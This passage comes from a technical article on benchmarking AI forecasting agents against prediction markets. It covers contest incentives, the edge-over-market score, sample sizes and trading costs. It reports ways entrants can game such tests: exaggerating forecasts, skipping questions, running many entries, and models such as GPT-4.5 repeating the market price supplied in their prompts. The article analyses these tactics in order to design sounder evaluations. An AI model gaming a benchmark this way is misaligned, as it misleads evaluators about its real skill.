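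How often such tactics increase a trader's reward depends on how the traders' information is related. Ban studied markets in which the traders' hints follow a normal distribution. With the logarithmic score, forecasting honestly right away was the best strategy only when the hints were not too closely correlated. With the Brier score, it was never the best strategy for someone who could forecast more than once. Ban proposes shrinking the rewards over time to discourage waiting, which works unless the hints are perfectly correlated, as in the earnings example.

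*Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion under different assumptions. It proves that a market like Hanson's guarantees honesty only if traders take part in a fixed order, each trader reports once and influences others only through that report, and traders expect that learning from others will not reduce their profits. Real markets rarely meet these conditions. The paper also designs markets that guarantee honesty without them, but the sponsor has to risk larger losses.

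Tests that keep forecasts secret until the deadline, as Foresight Arena does, avoid the problem because an agent has nobody to mislead. Metaculus took a simpler approach when it launched its bot tournaments in 2024. It kept each question open for 24 hours, hid the community's forecast during that time, and counted only a bot's forecast at the close, according to *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*. Agents that trade on real exchanges, as in Prediction Arena, have no such protection and could use these tactics themselves.

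### Contests that reward exaggeration

Secrecy does not make honest forecasting the best strategy when only the best score wins a prize. Suppose eleven agents forecast a single event with a 60% chance, and ten of them honestly report 0.6. If the eleventh does the same, all eleven tie, and it has a 9% chance of the prize. Reporting 0.7 instead would slightly worsen its expected Brier score, from 0.24 to 0.25, but raise its chance of winning to 60%, because it would win outright whenever the event happened.

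When several entrants exaggerate, an honest one may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a 50% chance of happening, for which Alice forecasts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not. Alice can win only by forecasting 0 or 1, either of which gives her a 50% chance.

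Adding questions makes it less attractive to exaggerate every forecast. If the eleven agents faced 300 independent events like the first one, an agent that reported 0.7 every time would beat its honest rivals only about 3% of the time. But if it reported the honest 0.6 on 299 questions and 0.7 on the last, it would win 60% of the time. Real rivals do not give identical forecasts, so an entrant has to work out which gambles are most likely to put it ahead.

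At least one contest winner has chosen his forecasts to improve his chance of a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled both the games and the forecasts his rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, where the prizes were. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this strategy gives organisers less accurate forecasts and leads entrants to spend effort on predicting one another.

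### Choosing winners by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, but a forecaster can choose any probability from 0 to 1. Some changes to a forecast therefore make no difference to who wins. Their solution is a lottery that gives better forecasters better odds. With n entrants, each one's chance of winning is:

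(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

The score here is 1 minus the Brier loss, so higher is better. In the contest with eleven agents, the honest forecast of 0.6 still gives a 1/11 (9.09%) chance of winning. A forecast of 0.7 raises the chance to 9.7% if the event happens and lowers it to 7.9% if it does not. The average is 9.00%, so exaggerating no longer helps.

Skill makes little difference to who wins this lottery. Even a perfect forecaster competing against ten hopeless ones would win only two times in eleven. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as entrants treat the questions as unrelated, so ten questions about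 the same election would be a problem.

The second lottery can require a very large number of questions. Suppose organisers want to be 95% sure that the winner of a contest with 100 entrants has an expected Brier score within 0.1 of the best. The second lottery guarantees this with about 440,000 questions, according to the formula that Frongillo and colleagues prove. If everyone were honest, choosing the entrant with the best total score would guarantee the same result with about 1,500. A real contest might need far fewer questions than either figure, since the formulas cover the worst case. Even so, FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and only 297 scored questions.

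Frongillo and colleagues offer a compromise that allows slight dishonesty. It also draws the winner at random, but uses total scores in a way that limits how much one forecast can change the odds of winning. An entrant whose forecast differs from its true belief by more than a small amount could always do better with another forecast. The method needs roughly as many questions as a contest in which everyone is honest.

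It would be hard to persuade developers to accept any of these methods, because the one with the best agent could lose the draw. The methods also work only if entrants care about the prize. If an organiser awards the prize by lottery but also publishes a ranking by average score, a developer who wants to advertise first place still has the same reason to exaggerate forecasts.

A lottery also cannot use every score. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that guarantees honesty can always favour the forecaster with the better logarithmic score, because that score has no lower limit. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score but caps forecasts, so the worst possible score is finite.

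### FutureEval's prizes

FutureEval's tournaments divide prize money according to peer scores, rather than by lottery or as a single prize. A bot's peer score on a question is 100 times the difference between its logarithmic score and the other bots' average logarithmic score. Metaculus adds up each bot's peer scores and divides the money among bots with positive totals, in proportion to the square of each total.

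Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* illustrates the rule with a $1,000 prize and 30 questions. A forecaster who averages +40 points totals 1,200 and wins $762. An equally good forecaster who joins halfway through totals 600 and wins $190, a quarter as much. One who averages +10 on all the questions wins $48. Metaculus's results for one bot tournament list $9,658 for the winner's 4,020 points and $4,477 for the runner-up's 2,737.

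Metaculus introduced this rule in 2024 to spread the money more widely. Under the previous rule, prizes grew exponentially with scores, and a single forecaster sometimes took more than 90% of the money. Sempere and Lawsen criticised Metaculus tournaments for encouraging people to distort their forecasts to reach the top few places. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* recalculated the prizes for past tournaments and found that, under the new rule, the winner's average share would fall from 41% to 21% and the top ten's share would rise from 61% to 73%.

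Squaring still rewards luck to some extent. The expected square of a bot's total score equals the square of its expected total plus the variance of the total, which measures how widely it could vary by chance. A bot can therefore gain from riskier forecasts if they do not lower its expected total too much. Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

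The spring 2026 results support this description, at least for the leading bots. The winner, GreeneiBot2, scored 5,442 points. Suppose this was also its expected total, and that on one question it had reported 0.7 when it and its rivals all estimated the probability at 0.6. The exaggeration would have lowered its expected total by 2.3 points, which by itself would have lowered the expected square of its total by about 25,000. The extra variance would have raised the expected square by only about 470. According to Metaculus, most prize winners in these tournaments set upper and lower limits on their bots' forecasts, which is the opposite of exaggerating.

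Weak bots benefit more from gambling, because a bot with a negative expected total can win money only by luck and loses nothing by finishing even lower. Since June 2025, Metaculus has paid no prizes below $50, so a small positive total may also earn nothing.

The squared rule also does little to discourage gambling by developers who care more about first place than about money. The runner-up, Preseen-Atlas, finished only 149 points behind GreeneiBot2, and the margin of error on each total was several times larger than that. Second place paid about 95% as much as first, so gambling for those 149 points could earn a developer little extra money, but the gain in publicity may have been much larger.

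### Skipping questions

An agent that can choose its questions can improve its average Brier score by skipping events with probabilities near 50%, because even a perfect forecaster expects a higher loss on those than on near-certain events.

Peer scores remove most of this advantage because they compare bots on the same question. If every bot gives 99.9% to an almost certain outcome, they all score zero. Ranking bots by total score also discourages them from answering only a few questions. In spring 2026, a bot called futuresearch answered 51 questions and winstonBot answered 137. Their average scores would have put both in the top five, but by total score they finished 41st and 21st. Metaculus notes that they may have been lucky on the few questions they answered.

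A bot can still raise its total score by choosing which questions to answer. A skipped question counts as zero, so a bot should skip any question on which it expects to do worse than the average rival. A developer whose bot is bad at numerical questions could have it answer only yes-or-no questions, and its total score would not reflect the weakness. Organisers could prevent this by scoring any bot that does not answer as if it had made a poor default forecast.

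Metaculus' separate leaderboard of AI models is less exposed to these tactics. Metaculus runs the models itself, so developers cannot adjust the forecasts or choose the questions, and it compares the models head to head.

### Entering many agents and advertising the best

A developer can also enter several versions of an agent and publicise whichever does best. That version's score then overstates its skill, even if every forecast was honest. In spring 2026, the 95% confidence intervals for the top ten bots' average scores were typically about 9 points wide. If a developer entered ten equally skilled bots whose scores varied independently, the best would on average score about 3.5 points above its true level. That is more than half the gap between the highest and lowest averages in the top ten (18.9 and 13.2). Versions of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes, so the real advantage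 would be smaller.

The more entries an analyst tests, the more will appear to beat the market by chance. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. If none had a real edge, testing each at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 26 false positives. Dominus found no entry that demonstrably beat the market.

Metaculus' general competition rules allow one entry per person and disqualify anyone who enters twice (Metaculus, 2025). The rules for bots in its *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* are looser. They allow one prize-eligible bot per user, which limits how many prizes a developer can win but not necessarily how many bots it can run. Two of the top five bots in spring 2026 were called Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, which suggests that they had the same developer. In Foresight Arena, a developer could hide such a connection by registering each agent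 under a different blockchain address.

Developers can also choose which results to mention. Besides its main tournaments, Metaculus runs MiniBench, a contest of about 60 questions, every two weeks. A developer that enters all year gets about 26 results and can advertise only the best one. New bots can join the main tournament at any time with zero points, so a developer whose bot has a negative total would gain by abandoning it and starting again under a new name, if Metaculus did not notice.

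The best protection is to choose the winner on one set of questions and measure its skill on another. Metaculus does this when it compares bots with professional forecasters. In spring 2026, it picked the ten best bots using only questions the professionals did not answer, then compared the two groups on the 99 questions the professionals did answer. Luck on the first set therefore gave a bot no advantage on the second.

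## How can forecasting skill be told apart from copying the market price?

The most direct way to tell forecasting skill from copying is to compare the agent's Brier score with the market's on the same questions. The difference is exactly zero for an agent that repeats the market price. Copying looks like skill on the Brier score alone because market prices are usually accurate. At least one leading model has copied them almost exactly.

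### Models that repeat the price

ForecastBench's tournament prompts include a recent price for each market question. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best of the AI models on these questions, ahead of several newer ones. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

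The market prices in GPT-4.5's prompts were about ten days old, so it was copying less accurate prices than were available. Dominus calculates that, over 3,175 resolved questions, the prices in the prompts had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for prices on the day the forecasts were due.

Copying also hid how fast models were improving. On market questions, the best models' Brier scores improved by 0.015 a year when the prompts included prices and by 0.036 a year when they did not.

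ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price, which shows how much the price affects their scores. According to Dominus, the models' median score on the Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made their forecasts worse. These models could not search for news, so they had little information to add to the price.

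Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 100 Prophet Arena events, giving the models both news and market data, only one of the two, or neither. On average, the models did best with both and worst with neither, but they did almost as well with market data alone as with both. Adding news mainly made the models' scores more alike. News helped more in politics than in sport or entertainment, and sometimes made forecasts worse. On two nearly identical questions about the price of Bitcoin, five days apart, the articles improved the forecasts for one and worsened them for the other.

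This comparison shows that a model can get most of a good score from the market price, but it doesn't show that every model copies the price. Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, the market gave Madrid a 74% chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both cited the market and the same articles, but GPT-4o lowered the chance to 70% because of Madrid's injuries and new coach, while Gemini raised it to 79% because Al Hilal's top scorer was out.

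The *Financial Times* compared an AI system's forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions with those of the market and superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, a post by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, summarises the results. In the backtest, which began with the November 2024 decision, the AI did about as well as the market. Its written reasoning suggests that this was because it drew on market prices. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it named Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities, as its starting points.

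Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters gave the cut a 100% chance, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that an earlier *Financial Times* analysis found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. But the Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the AI test can have covered only about 14 decisions, too few to tell whether the AI was slightly better or worse than the market. An AI model's explanation is also an unreliable guide to how it reached its number.

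### Good Judgment's criticism

The argument over copying intensified in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that a system from the company Cassi AI now ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment objected that the announcement did not mention GPT-4.5's copying, and that nobody had explored whether the top systems were forecasting independently or repackaging market prices.

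Good Judgment also argues that a system anchored to market prices cannot resist the market's overreactions. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards implying that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right.

Dominus's August 2026 analysis, which includes answers from the institute, is the closest thing to a reply. The institute told Dominus that tournament entrants have tools, so it compares them with the price on the day forecasts are due. An entrant that copies that price gets no credit for it, and one that copies the older price from the prompt will usually score slightly worse. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than an entrant that copied the price from the prompt.

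Some of the highest-ranked entries make forecasts very close to market prices. An anonymous entry called red-lizard was within half a point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts. Dominus warns that this similarity does not show how an entrant made its forecasts. About half of the market questions also have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster will be close to the market.

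Copying cannot explain Cassi's result, because its Brier score was 0.022 better than that of the due-date price, but luck might. Cassi's lead is not statistically significant after correcting for the testing of 527 entries. Dominus argues that no correction is needed because the institute had singled out Cassi beforehand. This argument is weak because the institute chose Cassi for its high rank, which was based on largely the same questions used to measure its lead.

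The superforecasters also had the market price for all 90 of their market questions, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So the human scores in this comparison do not measure independent forecasting either.

### Hiding the price

Testers can leave the price out of the prompt, as ForecastBench does on its baseline leaderboard. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) did the same in a backtest of ten models on 150 Kalshi markets, collecting forecasts at five points in each market's life, with and without web search. The correlation between the size of a model's errors and the size of the market's ranged from 0.19 for Intellect-3 to 0.41 for Grok 4.1-fast. A model that copied the current price exactly would have had a correlation of 1, so these models were not simply repeating it.

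Random mistakes also lower the correlation between a model's errors and the market's, so a low correlation does not show skill. Intellect-3 had the lowest correlation of all, and its Brier score with web search was 53% worse than the market's. A high correlation can arise without copying, because every sensible forecaster has a large error when an event with a 5% chance happens. These correlations are not comparable with GPT-4.5's 0.994, which is a correlation between forecasts and prices.

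An agent with web access may find the price anyway. Bastani and colleagues expect more capable models to look for relevant markets without being told to. Even an agent that never visits an exchange can read odds in a news story, and bookmakers offer odds on many of the same events. The articles that Prophet Arena supplied for the Real Madrid match included a page of betting odds and several previews that quoted them. If this was typical, the models that received only news still had indirect access to a price. This would affect most of the benchmark, since about three quarters of its events are about sport.

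A tester can block the exchanges' websites and check the agent's logs for odds, but cannot remove every article that mentions the odds. When the tester controls everything the agent reads, an experiment could measure copying directly. The tester would run the agent twice on the same material, changing only the stated market price from 0.55 to 0.65. If the forecasts differ by ten points, the agent is copying the price, whereas a three-point difference means it gives the price some weight but relies mostly on other evidence.

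Hiding the price also turns the test into a measure of how well the agent forecasts from scratch. Someone who needs a forecast would normally let the agent see the price, and a good forecaster would use it. To find out whether the agent adds anything to the market price, testers can show it the price and give no credit for repeating it.

### Edge over the market

This is what the edge over the market does. On one question it is:

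edge = (b − y)² − (p − y)²

Here b is the market price, p is the agent's forecast, and y is the outcome (1 or 0). Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call the average over all questions the Alpha Score.

If the true probability is q, the agent's expected Brier loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), as derived in the section on scoring. In the same way, the expected loss of the price is (b − q)² + q(1 − q). Subtracting the first from the second gives:

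expected edge = (b − q)² − (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) cancels, so a question's unavoidable uncertainty no longer affects the expected score. An agent maximizes its expected gain by reporting q exactly, which yields (b − q)². If the price b is 0.60 and the true chance q is 0.70, the expected gain is 0.01 for a forecast of 0.70, 0.0075 for a forecast of 0.65, and −0.0125 for a forecast of 0.85.

The edge also varies by chance. Multiplying out the squares gives b² − p² − 2y(b − p), in which only y is random. Since y has a variance of q(1 − q), the variance of the edge is:

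variance = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

If the agent submits the market price, p equals b and both formulas give zero, whatever the outcome. An agent that copies the price on every question therefore always scores zero, and luck cannot change its score.

Copying the market price with small random changes is worse than copying it exactly. Suppose the agent reports b + e, where b is the market price and e is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to the market's mistakes. Its expected edge is minus the average of e². Errors of about 5 percentage points lower the edge by 0.0025 per question, and errors of about 10 points lower it by 0.01. The loss is the same whether the price is good or bad, but when the price is good, the loss is hard to see in the raw Brier score. In a simulation by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, one noisy copier had a Brier score of 0.207, close to the market's 0.200, but its edge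 was clearly negative.

The results table from that simulation is not evidence about any real model, although it lists Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with small positive edges and Grok 4.1 and GLM-4.7 with negative ones. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov programmed three artificial agents to work from the true probabilities and two to copy the price with noise, and labeled them with the models' names. They explain this at the start of their results, but their introduction describes a live evaluation.

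Testers also have to choose when to take the market price they compare forecasts with. In ForecastBench, an agent that just copied the price on the due date would have beaten the price in the prompt by 0.0076 on average. If testers instead use a price from after the forecast, they penalise the agent for missing news it could not have seen. Foresight Arena's sample agent forecasts in the last ten minutes before the deadline, which is when the organisers record the price. This keeps the forecast and the price close in time, although someone could still try to move the price just before the deadline.

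### How good are market prices?

An agent could gain an edge without knowing anything about the events if market prices were badly calibrated. Suppose events priced at 0.60 happened 70% of the time. An agent could then change every 0.60 to 0.70 and gain an average edge of 0.01 on those questions.

In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published a study in *PNAS* of calibration on about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and the play-money site Manifold. The questions covered twelve subject areas and were open for hours to years. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the summary quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026). *The knowability of the future*, an earlier version of the study, also reports that forecasts were already well calibrated early on, when information was scarce.

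Forecasts were consistently too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and consistently too low for elections, according to *Study from Tel Aviv University* (Blizovsky, 2026), a report in Hebrew. An agent might therefore improve slightly on the market by forecasting below the market price on every question about war, without understanding any particular war.

Good calibration also does not mean that prices are informative, as the constant 27% forecast in the section on scoring showed. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) makes the same point about a sports market that prices every team at 50%.

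Separate evidence shows that some prices are informative. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) examines five years of Kalshi contracts on the next day's highest temperature in seven American cities. After the first hour of trading, a forecast derived from the prices had about 10% less error than the National Blend of Models, the most accurate single public forecast. The market did better in six of the seven cities. When the two disagreed, the public forecast later moved about four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it. An agent could therefore beat the public forecast by copying Kalshi's prices, and its score would impress a tester who did not check them.

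Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show how to separate an agent that corrects the market's calibration from one that has better information. They use a standard way of splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

To calculate these, the tester groups together forecasts of similar size. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecasts in a group and how often those events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often the events in each group happened and how often events happened overall. (This meaning of "resolution" has nothing to do with the official ruling on a question.) Resolution is high when a forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to those that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for the agent and the market, and it cancels when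 the tester subtracts one score from the other:

edge = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's miscalibration − agent's miscalibration)

An agent that forecasts 0.70 whenever the market price is 0.60 can improve calibration but not resolution, because it still groups events the same way the market does. To improve resolution, it has to distinguish between events that the market prices the same.

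This split would help interpret Prophet Arena's results. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 against the market's 0.187. Its average calibration error was 0.042 against the market's 0.069, so its small lead may come from better calibration rather than from knowing more about the events.

### Does the agent know anything the market doesn't?

An agent's forecasts can contain useful information even when its edge is negative. Suppose the price is 0.60, the true chance is 0.66, and the agent forecasts 0.80. The agent's forecast is correctly above the price but too high, so its expected edge is −0.016. A forecast of 0.65, a quarter of the way from the price to the agent's forecast, would have an expected edge of +0.0035.

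In general, a blend that gives the agent a weight of w has this expected edge:

2w(p − b)(q − b) − w²(p − b)²

When w is small, the first term matters most. It is positive if the agent's forecast and the true probability are on the same side of the price. Giving the agent a small weight therefore improves on the market price if, over many questions, the agent's disagreements with the price tend to be in the right direction. A noisy copier's disagreements are random, so they don't tend to be in the right direction, and blending an exact copy with the price leaves the price unchanged.

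*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, compares an AI forecasting system with the market price on 1,610 questions from a liquid prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. This is better evidence of independent information than a low correlation between the system's forecasts and the price, because random mistakes can lower the correlation but would not improve the combination. Testers still have to choose the weight for each forecast on a separate set of questions, or they may pick one that only happened to work on the test questions. They should also check that the improvement doesn't come only from correcting the market's calibration.

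Lee and colleagues looked at cases where Claude Opus 4.5's forecast differed from the market price by more than 20 percentage points. When the price was between 40% and 60%, the outcome favoured Claude's side 81% of the time. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, the outcome favoured Claude's side only 20% of the time, and Claude's Brier score was much worse than the market's. But 20% is still higher than the chance the price implied for Claude's side, which was under 10%. Claude may have been right about the direction of the market's error but wrong about its size, so moving the price slightly towards Claude's forecast might have made it more accurate.

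These results come from only 68 forecasts in the first group and 81 in the second, and some are repeated forecasts on the same market. Lee and colleagues relied on date filters to keep later information out of web searches, and such filters often fail. An agent that finds a leaked answer will be right when it disagrees with the market, even without forecasting skill.

### How many questions does a test need?

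A real edge over the market is usually small, so a test needs many questions to separate it from luck. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many, under four assumptions:

- The true probabilities are about 50%, where outcomes vary the most.
- The agent's forecast differs from the price by 15 points on each question.
- The questions are independent of one another.
- The tester accepts a 5% risk of seeing an edge where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

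The variance of the edge on one question is then 4 × 0.25 × 0.15² = 0.0225, which gives a standard deviation of 0.15. Over n questions, the standard error of the average edge is 0.15/√n. To keep the risk of a false positive at 5%, the tester counts an edge as real only if the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true edge must be another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in total. So:

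n = (2.487 × 0.15 / true edge)² ≈ 0.139 / (true edge)²

An edge of 0.02 takes about 350 questions to detect, and an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400. At seven questions per round, Foresight Arena would need 50 rounds to detect an edge of 0.02 and 199 rounds to detect an edge of 0.01.

The figure of 350 questions assumes a very good agent. If its forecasts differ from the price by 15 points, it has an edge of 0.02 only when the true probability differs from the price by about 14 points in the same direction, on average. An agent with the same edge whose forecasts differed from the price by 25 points would need about 970 questions, because larger differences from the price make its score more variable. Testing more agents also raises the number. A tester who compares 20 agents with the market and wants a 5% risk of even one false positive has to test each agent on about 750 questions.

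Only questions on which the agent disagrees with the price count towards these totals, because copying the price adds neither edge nor variance. GPT-4.5's forecasts were typically half a percentage point from the price. Even if every half-point change were exactly right, the average edge would be only 0.000025, and a tester would need about 250,000 questions to detect it. A test of ordinary size therefore cannot show whether GPT-4.5's small changes contained any skill.

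### Why related contracts count for less

The number of contracts in a test can greatly overstate the amount of evidence. The Prophet Arena results cover 72,136 contracts but only 1,367 events, an average of 53 contracts per event. One event might ask what Bitcoin's price will be at the end of 2026, with one contract for a price above $200,000 and another for a price above $220,000. If Bitcoin ends the year above $220,000, both resolve to Yes, and an agent that expected a sharp rise gains on both contracts from a single good forecast.

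A standard formula estimates how many independent questions a set of related ones is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here N is the number of contracts, m is the number per event, and r is the correlation between the agent's edges on contracts in the same event. If all events were the same size, a correlation of 0.1 would make Prophet Arena's 72,136 contracts equivalent to about 11,700 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce that to about 2,700. With a correlation of 1, the equivalent would be 1,367, the number of events.

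Yang and colleagues average the scores within each event before averaging across events, so an event with hundreds of contracts counts no more than an event with one. They give the Brier scores of GPT-5 and the market a margin of error of 0.006 each, which is twice the difference between the two scores. To tell whether GPT-5 beat the market, however, a tester needs the margin of error on that difference rather than on each score. It may be much smaller, because both were scored on the same events and GPT-5 could see the prices, so their scores tend to rise and fall together.

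Repeated forecasts on one question are related, and the 15,000 forecasts that Lee and colleagues collected concern only 150 outcomes. Separate events can also depend on the same news. Foresight Arena chooses its questions by trading volume and recent popularity, so several of the seven in a round could concern the same election or war. If the edges within each round had a correlation of 0.2, detecting an edge of 0.02 would take about 770 questions, or 110 rounds, instead of 350 questions. Testers can allow for this by treating each event, or each round, as a single observation when they calculate the margin of error.

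## What does trading profit measure when markets are thin?

Trading profit reflects forecasting skill, but also trading costs, bet sizes, choice of markets and luck. In a thin market, these other factors can easily outweigh skill. A good forecaster loses money if it pays too much for its contracts. Backing favourites can make money while they are winning unusually often, even if the agent forecasts poorly.

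### The case for profit

Zhang and colleagues, who ran Prediction Arena, argue that profit is a harder test than accuracy because an agent earns it only where the crowd is wrong. An agent that buys a contract at 99 cents and is right gains only one cent, which shows little about its ability, whereas at 20 cents it would gain 80. One such win could easily be luck, but an agent that wins these bets much more than 20% of the time probably knows something other traders don't. Trading also tests whether an agent can act on its beliefs, since it has to decide what to buy, how much to risk and when to sell.

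The edge over the market, described in the previous section, also rewards an agent only for being right where the market is wrong. If b is the market price, p is the agent's forecast and y is the outcome, the formula for the edge rearranges to:

edge = 2(p − b) × [y − (p + b)/2]

The edge equals the profit from buying 2(p − b) contracts at a price halfway between the market price and the forecast, or from selling if the forecast is below the market price. It therefore works like a trade in which the scoring rule sets the size of the bet and the agent gets a worse price the further its forecast is from the market price. On a real exchange, the agent chooses the size, and the price does not depend on its forecast.

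This means that profit penalizes overconfidence less. In an example from the previous section, an agent forecast 0.80 when the price was 0.60 and the true chance was 0.66, so its expected edge was negative. But buying one contract at 60 cents would give it an expected profit of six cents. A bet of fixed size has a positive expected profit whenever the agent is on the right side of the price, even if its forecast is too extreme.

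### What else affects profit

The same forecasts can make or lose money depending on bet size. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) replayed 58 forecasts that its agent had made on Polymarket, using different betting rules. Betting $10 on each forecast lost 10.7% of the money staked. Betting the same total, but with larger bets where the agent disagreed more with the price, lost 55.5%, because the agent was often most wrong where it disagreed most.

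The agent's own rules kept 42 of the trades and dropped the others for problems such as old prices, low confidence or little liquidity. At $10 each, the 42 trades lost 4.7%. With the agent's own bet sizes, the same trades gained 15.9%. Yet the forecasts behind them had a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The gain was only $131, and part of it came from contracts that had not resolved, so a few lucky large bets could explain it.

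The agent based its bet sizes on the Kelly criterion, a formula for the bet that makes an account grow fastest in the long run. For a contract that costs c and a forecast probability p, the stake is (p − c)/(1 − c) of the account. At a price of 0.55, a forecast of 0.60 leads to a stake of 11%, and a forecast of 0.80 to a stake of 56%. An overconfident agent can therefore be right that a contract is underpriced and still bet far too much. *Beyond Forecasting* reduces this risk by staking only a quarter of the Kelly amount.

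Profit also depends on timing. A contract that costs 55 cents and has a 60% chance of paying $1 returns 9% on average, which is excellent if it resolves in ten days and mediocre if it takes a year. If the agent sells before the contract resolves, its profit depends on what other traders will pay, not on the outcome.

Even accuracy can be a poor guide to profit, because it counts a correct bet at 95 cents the same as one at 20 cents. *Beyond Forecasting* cites an experiment by Jang, Kim and Zhang in which training an agent for accuracy made it more accurate but less profitable, and the most accurate agent lost 14.8%.

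### A thin order book

Suppose an agent correctly believes that Yes has a 60% chance. The highest bid is $0.50, and sellers offer 100 contracts at $0.55, 200 at $0.58 and more at $0.62. The midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask is $0.525. If the agent could buy 300 contracts at that price, its expected gain would be 300 × ($0.60 − $0.525) = $22.50.

But nobody is selling at 0.525, so the agent has to buy at the price sellers are offering. On Kalshi it also pays a fee. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives the fee for accepting an offer as 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price.

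| Contracts | Price | Expected gain before fees | Fee | Expected gain after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | $5.00 | $1.73 | $3.27 |
| 200 | 0.58 | $4.00 | $3.41 | $0.59 |
| Total: 300 | 0.57 on average | $9.00 | $5.14 | $3.86 |

At the real prices, the agent makes $9 of the $22.50 before the fee, which takes more than half of the $9. The agent's forecast is equally good in all three cases.

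Smaller gains are also much harder to tell from luck. On this bet, the agent either wins about $124 or loses about $176 after fees. By the standard used in the previous section (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain), a tester would need about 260 independent bets to detect an average gain of $22.50 per bet. The tester would need about 1,650 bets to detect a gain of $9 and about 9,000 to detect $3.86.

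### Spreads and fees on Kalshi and Polymarket

Real order books can look much like this one. Bürgi and colleagues show a Kalshi market from May 2025 on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. The best bid for Yes was 28 cents and the best ask was 32 cents. Only $33.60 worth of contracts was available at 32 cents, but another $3,336 worth was available at 33 cents.

Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured order books for 600 Polymarket markets between February and April 2026. The median spread was 4% of the price, or about two cents, for contracts near 50 cents, and about 18% for contracts below 10 cents. In a typical market, the best prices accounted for only 14% of the quantity on offer at the ten best price levels, so a large order would soon fill at worse prices. Zhang and colleagues say spreads are often two to five cents.

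Kalshi's fee is highest for a 50-cent contract, at 1.75 cents. As a share of the money staked, though, the fee falls as the price rises, from 6.3% at 10 cents to 3.5% at 50 cents and 0.7% at 90 cents. Traders who post an offer and wait used to pay no fee, but according to River Markets, they now pay about a quarter of the full rate.

These costs add up quickly for an agent that trades often. Suppose it buys at 52 cents and sells at 49 cents before the market moves. It loses three cents to the spread and 3.5 cents to the two fees, a total of 6.5 cents, or 12.5% of its stake. If it stakes 5% of its account each time, 30 such round trips will cost it about 17% of the account.

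### Makers, takers and long shots

An agent's results also depend on whether it posts offers (as a maker) or accepts them (as a taker). Bürgi and colleagues studied more than 46,000 Kalshi contracts up to April 2025 and found an average return after fees of −31% for takers and −10% for makers. These averages give a 3-cent contract the same weight as a 90-cent one, so they are much worse than the return on the total money staked. Before fees, that return is zero because one trader's gain is another's loss.

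Most of the losses came from long shots. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Small pricing errors have a large effect on returns from cheap contracts. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time instead of 5%, its buyers lose 40% on average.

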